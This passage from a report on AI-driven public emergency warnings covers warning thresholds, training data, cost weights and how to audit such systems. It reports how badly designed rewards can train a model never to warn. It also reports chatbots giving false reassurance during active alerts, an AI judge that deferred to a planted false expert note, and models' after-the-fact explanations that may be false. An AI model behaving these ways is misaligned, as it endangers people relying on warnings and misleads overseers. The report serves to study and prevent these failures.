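The researchers therefore combined two models. The first checks whether the costs are known and, if they are, passes the case to a second model trained only on making decisions. This pair was the best arrangement for five of the six models, handling 88 to 99 percent of all cases correctly from start to finish.

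The experiment treated making no decision as the correct response when a penalty was missing. Copying that rule directly into a warning system could be dangerous, because making no decision in an emergency has the same effect as staying silent. Often the missing number would not change the answer. If the chance of a flood is 30 percent and the penalty for a miss is 20, warning is the better choice as long as the penalty for a false alarm is below about 8.6, so it doesn't matter whether that penalty is 1 or 3. The model should report the gap, use a default that the authority chose beforehand, and request the number only if the answer depends on it.

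A model may also lack evidence it needs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of their training questions, so the model had to learn to recognize when information was missing. A trainer could do the same with emergencies by hiding the alert feed in some examples, replacing it with an outdated copy in others, and rewarding answers that disclose the problem. As an earlier section described, merely instructing a model to disclose that it could not see alerts did little to reduce false reassurance.

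Such training would require deciding what a good answer looks like. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence, or give its best guess with very low confidence and point out the missing information. Someone who smells smoke needs parts of both answers. The chatbot should tell them that it can't see any alerts and that they should go outside anyway.

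### Rewards that teach the wrong threshold

A model trained by reinforcement learning will adopt whatever threshold for warning its rewards imply, even if nobody chose that threshold. The table shows several ways of scoring warnings, none of which gives points for correctly staying silent.

| Correct warning | False alarm | Miss | The model learns to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | Above 50% |
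| 0 | −1 | 0 | Never, unless certain |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | Always |
| 0 | −1 | −20 | Above 4.8% |
| +1 | −0.05 | 0 | Above 4.8% |

Penalizing false alarms and missed warnings equally trains a model to stay silent when the chance of danger is 30 percent, because warning has an expected penalty of 0.7 and silence has one of 0.3. But if a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed warning does 20, the expected harm is 0.7 from warning and 6 from silence.

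The second row describes a reviewer who looks only at the warnings a system has sent and marks down the false ones. Misses are not penalized, so the system's safest policy is never to warn. The last row shows that a trainer who grades only sent warnings can still get the right threshold if correct warnings score high enough. This scheme has the same form as one that Tan and colleagues discuss for quiz questions, in which a right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer carries a penalty that sets how sure the model must be to answer.

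Performance targets for human forecasters are somewhat like a training objective for a model. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, point out that an agency gets its best false alarm ratio by never warning and its best probability of detection by always warning. Their employer, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, set yearly targets for its fire weather warnings of at least 70 percent detection and at most 40 percent false alarms. Near the end of a year with good detection and too many false alarms, a forecaster who cared only about the targets would warn only if a dangerous day were almost certain.

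The fall in US tornado detection after 2011, described earlier, looks like a response to such pressure. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, link forecasters' higher threshold for issuing warnings to calls for fewer false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had not faced the same complaints, showed little or no change.

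Detection of weak tornadoes fell most, so the forecasters seem to have used some judgment about where to cut back. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the official targets are the same whatever a tornado's strength. A model trained to meet those targets might not use similar judgment, because its training would not reward it for taking more care over the deadliest tornadoes.

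Taggart and colleagues address this by setting the penalties in advance, based on the actual losses that errors cause, so that following the intended threshold also gives the best expected score. Their method can give more weight to errors about severe events and less to near misses. Taggart and Wilke later developed a score for warnings with several levels, which likewise rewards forecasters who give accurate probabilities and follow the stated rule.

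Many chatbots learn partly from people who rate their answers, and these ratings can also set a hidden threshold for when to warn. Raters see the reply but usually don't find out what happened to the person who asked. If they prefer calm answers, the model will learn to reassure people without anyone having decided that it should.

### Learning to write the message

The largest collection of training material for warnings, *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025), deals with wording. It contains more than 100,000 messages for nearly 18,000 scenarios of 13 types. The scenarios are based on descriptions of natural disasters from the US government's archive of past alerts and descriptions of attacks from the Global Terrorism Database. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each description into an ordered list of events and wrote a warning of up to 300 characters for each event,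 using instructions that drew on expert advice about tone and on federal safety guidance.

Each good message has three deliberately bad versions, with the wrong tone, the wrong advice or both. In a scenario where rain has saturated the ground, the good message tells people to move indoors during heavy rain and avoid unnecessary driving. The worst version says "Saturated Ground Chaos!" and suggests mopping up around the house with towels. Two experts read 1,000 of the good messages and found wrong advice in only five.

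The researchers used the collection to train Llama 3.1 8B with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning used only good messages, while ORPO used good and bad versions together. Both brought the model's messages closer to the reference messages than prompting with a few examples did. Supervised fine-tuning came closest, but another language model's evaluations did not clearly favor either method. The researchers therefore continued with supervised fine-tuning, which was cheaper.

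Showing the model its earlier messages about the same emergency also helped. Safety guidance in the prompt mattered most for types of emergency left out of training. For those, the judge preferred messages from the model trained with guidance 63 to 74 percent of the time. A separate model trained to repair bad messages also did well.

*CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) extended the work to Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek. One native speaker per language translated the messages for 1,000 events. The researchers then trained a single model on all five languages. In each language, its messages were closer to the reference messages than the untrained model's were.

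However, automatic scores missed serious faults. When the prompt included the safety guidance, the Bulgarian speaker rejected every version of the message for 13 of 50 events because of errors in the text, yet the automatic scores were normal. Four of the five speakers preferred the model without the guidance. The guidance may no longer have helped because that model had already been trained on these types of emergency.

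Both projects compared their results with an untrained version of a small model from 2024, so they do not show that the strongest current models need this training.

A model can't learn when to send a warning from either collection. Every event in *CrisiText* has a message, and there are no cases where the right response is to wait, check or send nothing. GPT-4o-mini also had the full list of events before it wrote any messages, so the first message in a scenario could reflect later events. Its instructions were also to avoid speculation. A model trained on such examples might have trouble writing that a leak is possible but not confirmed, as the fictional Dale County needed to.

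A dataset for teaching a model when to warn would pair the evidence available at a given moment with the best action to take then. It would include many uneventful periods, as well as alarming reports that turned out to be either false alarms or real emergencies. The good messages in *CrisiText* could still serve as examples of how to word the warnings.

### Who should set the costs

Someone has to choose the weights, here the 1 and the 20. Weather agencies have long chosen how much rain or wind deserves a warning, but Taggart and colleagues note that agencies less often choose explicitly how to weigh a miss against a false alarm. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated those weights for tornado warnings.

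When agencies have asked how many false alarms are acceptable, they have not always asked the people at risk. NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, was missing its target for tornado false alarms in 2005. It defended the result by citing surveys in which emergency managers and the media found more false alarms "tolerable" in return for longer lead times and better detection. It did not cite the views of mobile home residents, who might have agreed.

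For an official warning, the alerting authority should decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency, because it answers to the public for the result. It could start by working out the ratio its past decisions imply, then ask residents whether they agree with it. Taggart and colleagues recommend this kind of consultation and think a range of ratios can be suitable. The authority should publish the ratio it chooses.

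The company that trains the model should not build in one fixed ratio between the harm of a missed warning and the harm of a false alarm. These harms differ between a coastal town with one road out and a city with many, and they change when the town builds a second road. If the model has learned to apply whatever values it receives, as in Yamin and colleagues' experiments, each authority can supply its own and change them without retraining the model. Outsiders can then see which values the system used.

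When a chatbot advises one person, no public authority decides how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed warning. The user can state some preferences, but a frightened person will not fill in a form, so the developer has to choose a default. That default affects far more people than any county's threshold does, and it deserves at least as much public scrutiny. The developer should also limit how far a conversation can shift it. A user who says that false alarms annoy them may reasonably want fewer messages about thunderstorms, but that is weak evidence that they don't want to be woken for a possible flood.

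### Too few disasters to learn from

Severe events are rare even in large records. Taggart and colleagues compared two forecasting systems, one automatic and one edited by meteorologists, on 78,713 daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. More than 100 millimeters of rain fell in only 114 of those cases. Misses made up 87 percent of the automatic system's penalty and about half of the edited system's. But the total penalties were so close that two years of data were not enough to tell which system was better.

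*CrisiText* has about 2,000 scenarios each for thunderstorms and winter weather, but only 130 for tsunamis and 70 for volcanoes. Most of the earthquake alerts in its source archive were tests, so a language model invented all 100 earthquake scenarios. A model can learn from invented disasters how to phrase an alert, but not how often a given pattern of reports turns out to be a real emergency, because the model that invented them lacked that information.

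Trainers can make disasters a larger share of the examples than they are in practice, but the model will then overestimate the chance of disaster. Suppose half of the training cases are disasters, while in practice only 1 in 1,000 such situations becomes one. If the model's probabilities are accurate for the training cases and it outputs a 90 percent chance, the true chance in practice is about 0.9 percent. Trainers can correct for this with a simple formula, but only if they know roughly how often the danger occurs.

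The shortage affects the four skills unequally. A model can practice weighing the consequences of errors and noticing missing information on loans and machine parts, and it can learn good wording from invented emergencies. But to learn to estimate the probability of a particular danger, it needs real outcomes. Small floods, brush fires that crews put out and false reports that someone followed up can supply them. These are far more common than catastrophes, and most begin with the same kinds of evidence, such as gauge readings and worried callers. An emergency office would have to record what it knew and when, even when it sent no warning, and then find out what happened, because a model can't learn from a report of smoke that nobody checked.

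## How to audit an AI system that warns the public

An emergency office that records what it knew and when can use those records both to train an AI system and to audit one. Without these records, an auditor can see only which warnings went out and what happened afterward, which isn't enough to tell whether the system decided well.

### What to record

The table shows what the record might contain for the fictional Dale County, which told residents to go indoors because of a possible chemical leak.

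| Entry | Dale County's record |
|---|---|
| Evidence at the time | Two 911 calls about a sharp smell and stinging eyes; light, changing wind |
| Evidence missing | No gas reading; plant supervisor not answering the phone |
| Probability of danger | No figure possible, but judged well above the threshold of 0.4% |
| Costs assumed | $10 per household for staying in; $5,000 for breathing the gas, half of it preventable |
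| System | Versions of the model and its instructions |
| Draft | Full text, including "a chemical release has occurred" |
| Human edits | Duty officer changed this to "possible chemical release" |
| Times | Recommended 9:37, approved 9:39, sent 9:40, all-clear sent 9:58 |

The office should store copies of the evidence instead of links to it. The US weather service's public data feed mainly provides alerts that are still in force. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* therefore relied on alerts saved as they appeared, and it lacks those issued while the computer was asleep, which could not be recovered. Official figures also change. On the night of the tsunami sirens, Washington State's staff saw a magnitude of 7.5, which the warning center later revised. Someone judging what they did at 7:14 p.m. needs the original figure.

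Decisions not to warn need the same record as decisions to warn, and they are the easiest to lose because no message goes out. A system that checks a river every minute makes 525,600 decisions a year, nearly all of them trivial. It could keep a full record whenever the estimated danger exceeds a tenth of the warning threshold, plus a random 1 in 1,000 of the other decisions, or about 500 a year. The random sample is necessary because a system that wrongly estimates every danger as zero would never trigger a full record.

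### Judging a decision without its outcome

Suppose two counties each learn that their dam has a 3 percent chance of failing tonight. Both stay silent because the risk is below the 4.8 percent warning threshold from earlier sections. If one dam fails, only that county's decision will lead to an inquiry, even though the two decisions were equally sound.

People find it hard to judge a decision the same way whether it turns out well or badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their outcomes. The students knew they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it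 with 692 people and found the same bias.

Learning the outcome also makes people overestimate how predictable it was. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites evidence of similar shifts in language models, so an AI reviewer may need the same precautions as a human one.

An auditor can give reviewers the record up to the moment of the decision and have them write down how likely they think the danger was and whether they would have issued a warning, before they learn what happened. The cases should include many in which nothing happened, or reviewers will guess that every case ended in disaster. Reviewers should also consider whether the system ought to have had better evidence. For example, staying silent may have been reasonable given the available river gauge readings, even though the office running the system should have repaired a broken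 gauge upstream.

Reviewers should also reach their own verdicts before seeing one another's. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked whether a program had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But one had also seen a false note from a supposed expert reporting a failure, and it deferred to the note and failed the program.

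The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster really believed, match what happened, or help people make better decisions. An auditor can check the first from a single record. If a system estimated a 10 percent chance of danger and stayed silent when its threshold for warning was 4.8 percent, it made a mistake, even though the danger would not occur nine times out of ten.

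Auditors need many cases to judge whether a system's probability estimates are accurate. If a system has given 200 separate dangers a 5 percent chance each, about 10 should have happened, though the number would usually vary between 4 and 16 by chance. Thirty would show that the system was underestimating the danger. With only 20 such cases, there is a 36 percent chance that none happens even if the estimates are perfect.

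Good calibration isn't enough. The imaginary county in the first section had 20 dangerous days in 1,000. A system that estimated a 2 percent chance of danger every day would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimate would never reach the threshold, so it would miss all 20.

### Replaying past emergencies

A replay test runs the system on a recorded situation and shows it only what was known at each moment. It's quick and harmless, and an office can repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model. But a language model's training data may include accounts of the disaster. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that instructing a model to ignore later information does not work, because models cannot reliably identify when they learned something.

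Even a partial memory of an event can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model would have given a flood a 10 percent chance without any memory of it, but a faint memory of the news moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 55 percent. Its Brier penalty, the squared error described in the previous section, falls from 0.81 to 0.20. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that in this simple model of leakage, half the leaked information always gives three-quarters of the full benefit. The benefit is largest for surprising, widely reported events such as the Eaton Fire and the Texas flood, so the disasters an auditor would most like to replay are among the least trustworthy tests.

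The usual check for leaked answers compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of it on five leading models, using only questions whose answers came too late for any of the models to have learned them. Four models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which an auditor would have mistaken for a sign of leaked answers. Models know more about the period just before their training ended, so they have an advantage on events close to it even when no answers have leaked.

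Auditors can separate the effect of leaked answers from that of outdated knowledge by comparing the model with an older one. Suppose the model scores 10 points better on floods before its training cutoff than on later ones. An older model, trained before any of these floods, scores 7 points better on the earlier group than on the later one. If both models' knowledge goes out of date in the same way, about 3 of the 10 points come from leaked answers.

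Search tools can leak answers too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began. An auditor should turn off live search during a replay and use saved evidence. The safest events to replay are those that happened after the model's release. Small brush fires and minor floods from the office's own log are next best, since few people wrote about them.

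A replay also can't provide evidence no one collected. If the system requests a traffic camera image from 11 p.m. that no one saved, the auditor can record that the request was sensible but can't find out what the system would have done with the image.

### What the test cases should include

Paleka and colleagues point out that the news rarely covers things that predictably failed to happen, so cases built from news reports contain too many disasters. Most cases should come from ordinary nights, including some with heavy rain or a few odd calls.

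The auditor should group cases with conflicting reports separately. For example, callers could report a fire where commanders see none, and turn out to be right in half the cases, with similar early evidence throughout. A system that always believes the same side would then fail half of them. Hoaxes should range from a single implausible call to several callers using the same script and recorded gunfire, like the calls the universities received in August 2025. The auditor should pair hoaxes with real shootings so that a system can't pass by dismissing every such call.

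Some cases should contain messages that a system must not pass on, such as alerts marked as tests or exercises. An early version of the weather study included tsunami tests by mistake. Other cases should contain alerts that have expired or have impossible dates. According to the FCC, American broadcasters' equipment already has to reject alerts that have expired or are dated more than 15 minutes in the future.

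The auditor should also withhold evidence from the system in some cases to see whether it admits that it doesn't know. Lawson proposes a scorecard for forecasts that measures admitted ignorance separately from accuracy. A warning system's score should fall both when the system hides a gap in its evidence and when it claims not to know despite having good evidence.

### Running silently beside the staff

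In silent running, the system receives live data but only logs its recommendations, while the staff make decisions as usual. Because the outcomes haven't happened yet, they can't be in the model's training data. Paleka and colleagues call testing on undecided events the gold standard, though it is slow. Silent running also reveals faults that a replay of past events would miss, such as a data feed that fails during power cuts.

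The staff shouldn't see the system's recommendations, or the auditor won't have two independent judgments to compare. The staff's warnings can also affect the evidence the system receives. If Washington's sirens set off a wave of calls, for example, a system that recommended a tsunami warning because of those calls should get no credit. The auditor should therefore compare only the judgments that the staff and the system reached before the first public message.

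If the system found a danger that the staff had missed, staying silent would be indefensible. Someone outside the control room should therefore read the system's most serious recommendations and be free to call the duty officer. The call won't spoil the comparison for that event, because the log will already show when the system made the recommendation.

A fair comparison also has to separate skill from caution. In the Australian rainfall comparison described earlier, Taggart and colleagues found that the automatic forecast underestimated heavy rain and the edited one overestimated it. Correcting each for its bias improved the automatic forecast's score by 3 percent and the edited forecast's by 7 percent. An office might therefore get much of the improvement it hopes to get from a new system by correcting the bias in its existing forecasts.

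Silent running can't show whether an official would have approved the recommendation, or whether anyone would have left home because of it.

### Live drills

A live drill tests the people and equipment that the other two methods leave out. The auditor feeds an invented emergency to the system, the duty officer decides whether to approve its alert, and the alert goes to a set of test phones. Halfway through, the auditor can reveal that the plant name was wrong and measure how long a correction takes to reach every phone.

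The drill should run on a connection that can't reach the public, so that it can't send out a false alert as Hawaii's missile drill did. Other drills have to reach the public, because a laboratory test can't show whether people will hear a siren indoors. An order from the FCC (2018) changed the American broadcast alert rules to support more effective public tests and exercises and to prevent false alerts.

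People who know they are in a drill don't behave as they would in a real emergency. Quick approval of a warning during a Tuesday afternoon drill is weak evidence that approval would be quick at 3 a.m., and residents who ignore a test siren may still respond to a real one.

### How many real events are enough

If a system misses a share m of real dangers, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent limit on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n.

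| Real events, none missed | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

An auditor needs about 300 events with no misses to show that a system's miss rate is below 1 percent, which is the basis for the 300 alerts mentioned in an earlier section. If the system misses one danger, the auditor needs about 470 events in total, and if it misses two, about 630. A county with two serious floods a year would take 150 years to reach 300.

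A hundred such counties using the same version of a system could together reach 300 in eighteen months. But one storm can flood ten counties, and those floods are not independent tests. The 69 alert cases in the weather study came from only 59 separate events. Pooling the counties' results can also hide poor results in one county with a badly placed gauge.

Occasions without real danger are far more common than those with it, so an auditor can measure the false alarm rate within weeks but will have only weak evidence about missed dangers. A supplier who wants a better report next year will find it easier to reduce false alarms, even if that means missing more real dangers.

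The 3/n limit also accounts only for chance in which cases are sampled. It assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure, and the weather study shows how wrong that assumption can be. In a 16-case pilot, telling a model to disclose that it couldn't see alerts seemed to eliminate false reassurance. In the full test, 44.9 percent of answers under the same instruction gave false reassurance.

Changes in the cases and the scoring between the pilot and the later test probably explain more of the gap in failure rates than chance does. The study attributes the gap to the pilot's small sample, since zero failures in 16 is compatible with a rate of up to 19 percent. But if the pilot's true rate had been 44.9 percent, as in the later test, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

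In the full test, an automated search for telltale phrases missed 53 of the 57 false reassurances that the author found by reading the answers, and it raised 17 flags that the author rejected. Most people would recognize "a calm evening, with no immediate threat" as reassuring, but a search for "no active alerts" would not find it.

If an automated check catches only 7 percent of failures, a clean result is very weak evidence that the system works. Suppose the check examines 300 answers given during real alerts and flags none. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 14 percent, compared with 1 percent if the check caught every failure. Before using an automated check, an auditor should have two people independently label a sample of answers, including many that the check passed, and work out what share of failures it catches.

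An audit should also count crashes. In the weather study, the full product returned no answer in three of the 69 alert cases, probably because the situations were complicated and the answers exceeded a length limit. The reported result of zero false reassurances in 66 cases excludes those three, in which the people asking would have received no warning.

### When fewer false alarms means more misses

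The table shows what happens if the imaginary county raises its warning threshold without getting any better at recognizing danger.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms | 24 | 5 |
| Misses | 4 | 8 |
| False alarm ratio | 60% | 29% |
| Probability of detection | 80% | 60% |
| Total harm (false alarm 1, miss 20) | 104 | 165 |
| Separation between danger and quiet | 2.8 | 2.8 |

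The false alarm ratio has halved, but so many more dangers go unwarned that total harm rises by more than half. The last row is a measure from signal detection theory, which Brooks and Correia used to study American tornado warnings. The theory assumes that the evidence before a real danger and the evidence on a quiet day each follow a bell curve, and the measure is how many standard deviations apart the two curves are. A better system moves the curves further apart, while raising the threshold only changes how much evidence the forecaster needs before warning. For tornado warnings, the separation stayed about the same after 2011, when forecasters raised their threshold.

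The Australian rainfall forecasts show the same trade-off. If a warning means a forecast of more than 50 millimeters of rain, the counts published by Taggart and colleagues give a false alarm ratio of 47 percent for the automatic system and 61 percent for the edited one. But the automatic system missed 296 of the 524 wet days, while the edited one missed 178. If a miss counts as much as three false alarms, roughly the weight the researchers chose, the two systems perform about equally. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the edited forecast would be much better, provided neither system changed when it warned.

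Combining the results into a single familiar score can bring back the same problem. The critical success index divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. Taggart and colleagues give the probability above which a warning improves this score, which is 27 percent for the county before the change. A system trained to maximize the index would therefore stay silent at 20 percent, even though the county's own costs justify a warning above 5 percent.

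Average lead time can mislead too. The official American figure counts an unwarned tornado as having a lead time of zero, so warning of every tornado 9 minutes ahead gives the same average as warning of half of them 18 minutes ahead and missing the rest. Until October 2007, the official probability of detection also counted a warning issued after the tornado had formed as a success. Brooks and Correia point out that a system could have scored 100 percent without warning of any tornado in advance.

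An auditor should therefore publish several measures together:

| Measure | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| False alarms, misses and late warnings, each counted separately | A better false alarm ratio achieved by missing more dangers |
| Total harm, using costs published before the test | Whether that trade was worth making |
| Separation between danger and quiet | Whether the system improved or only became more cautious about warning |
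| Share of dangers warned of with enough time to act | Warnings that count as correct but come too late |
| Number of people warned who were never in danger | Areas drawn much too large |
| Time from finding an error to correcting it on every channel | Slow or partial corrections |
| Warnings withdrawn and then reissued | A threshold that the estimate keeps crossing |

The fifth measure, which is easy to forget, is how much of the warned area the hazard never touched. Stumpf and Smith (2016) noted that American verification of storm warnings did not measure this. Without it, a tornado warning for three towns counts as a complete success if a tornado crosses one street.

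### Grading warnings that were nearly right

Most of these measures still treat a warning as either right or wrong. *Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes* summarizes a finer scheme that Lindsey Barnes and colleagues proposed in 2007. It grades each event as unwarned, under-warned, perfectly warned, over-warned or falsely warned, depending on how far off the warning was in place, time and intensity. A tornado warning that is wrong by two minutes then gets a better grade than one that is wrong by two hours.

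An auditor can record an AI system's errors in place, intensity and time separately to see which part of the system needs work. If a county warns two streets of a flood and the water covers four, the county under-warned in place. If it orders an evacuation and the water only reaches people's ankles, it over-warned in intensity. Errors in place might come from a bad map, and errors in time from slow approval.

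The scheme had no formula for turning these grades into a score. Taggart and colleagues later supplied one for errors in intensity. It reduces the penalty when the measured value is close to the warning threshold. Suppose an authority warns of more than 100 millimeters of rain and sets the discount distance at 20 millimeters. If 95 millimeters fall, the false alarm gets a quarter of the full penalty, and if 60 fall, it gets all of it. The discount slightly changes when a warning is worth issuing, so the authority has to include it in the system's instructions as well as in the score.

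Britain's Met Office has also given partial credit to warnings that were nearly right about place or time, according to the World Meteorological Organization. Without partial credit, a warning for the wrong side of a county boundary counts as two failures, a false alarm on one side and a miss on the other, which seems harsh on the forecaster. Partial credit is useful for finding out what to improve, but the published count of misses should still include these cases, because people on the unwarned side got no warning.

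Many false alarms may be near misses. Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson examined 13,593 American tornado false alarms from 2000 to 2004 and found that only 31.6 percent came on days with no confirmed tornado anywhere in the forecast office's area. That area can cover dozens of counties, so a tornado on the same day was not necessarily close.

Some of those false alarms were probably correct, because weak tornadoes in sparsely populated areas often go unconfirmed. The National Weather Service verifies warnings against instruments and reports from trained spotters, and these areas have few of either. An auditor has to search for damage just as carefully in places the system didn't warn, because otherwise the audit will count its successes but leave out the tornadoes it missed.

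### After-action reviews and reports of false alerts

An after-action review reconstructs a single event to find out why a warning failed, which scores from hundreds of cases can't show. The review of the Eaton Fire had to rely partly on conflicting memories of what field staff had requested. A record of each request would have resolved the conflict.

A reviewer can rerun an AI system on the stored evidence, which is impossible with a person, and change one thing at a time, for example by restoring a missing data feed or lowering the threshold. If the system warns an hour earlier with the feed restored, the missing feed probably caused the delay. The reviewer should run each version several times, because a model's answers vary, and the supplier has to keep the old model available. Asking the model to explain itself afterward is a poor substitute, because its explanation may be plausible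 but false.

Reviews usually follow disasters, so they seldom examine bad decisions that turned out well. An office could also review a few randomly chosen decisions each month, including some in which the system issued no warning and nothing happened.

American law requires a broadcaster or cable company that discovers it has sent a false alert to email the FCC within 24 hours with whatever details it has. In 2021 the FCC adopted rules that let the Federal Emergency Management Agency and state, local, Tribal and territorial governments report false alerts sent over broadcast systems or to phones.

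These rules concern alerts that went out, so they don't require anyone to report a missed warning, or a chatbot that told someone in a flood zone there was nothing to worry about. A county can cover part of this gap in its contract by requiring the supplier to report false alerts and serious misses within 24 hours of discovering them. The supplier should also have to notify every other county that runs the same version, because the same evidence could lead to the same mistake there.
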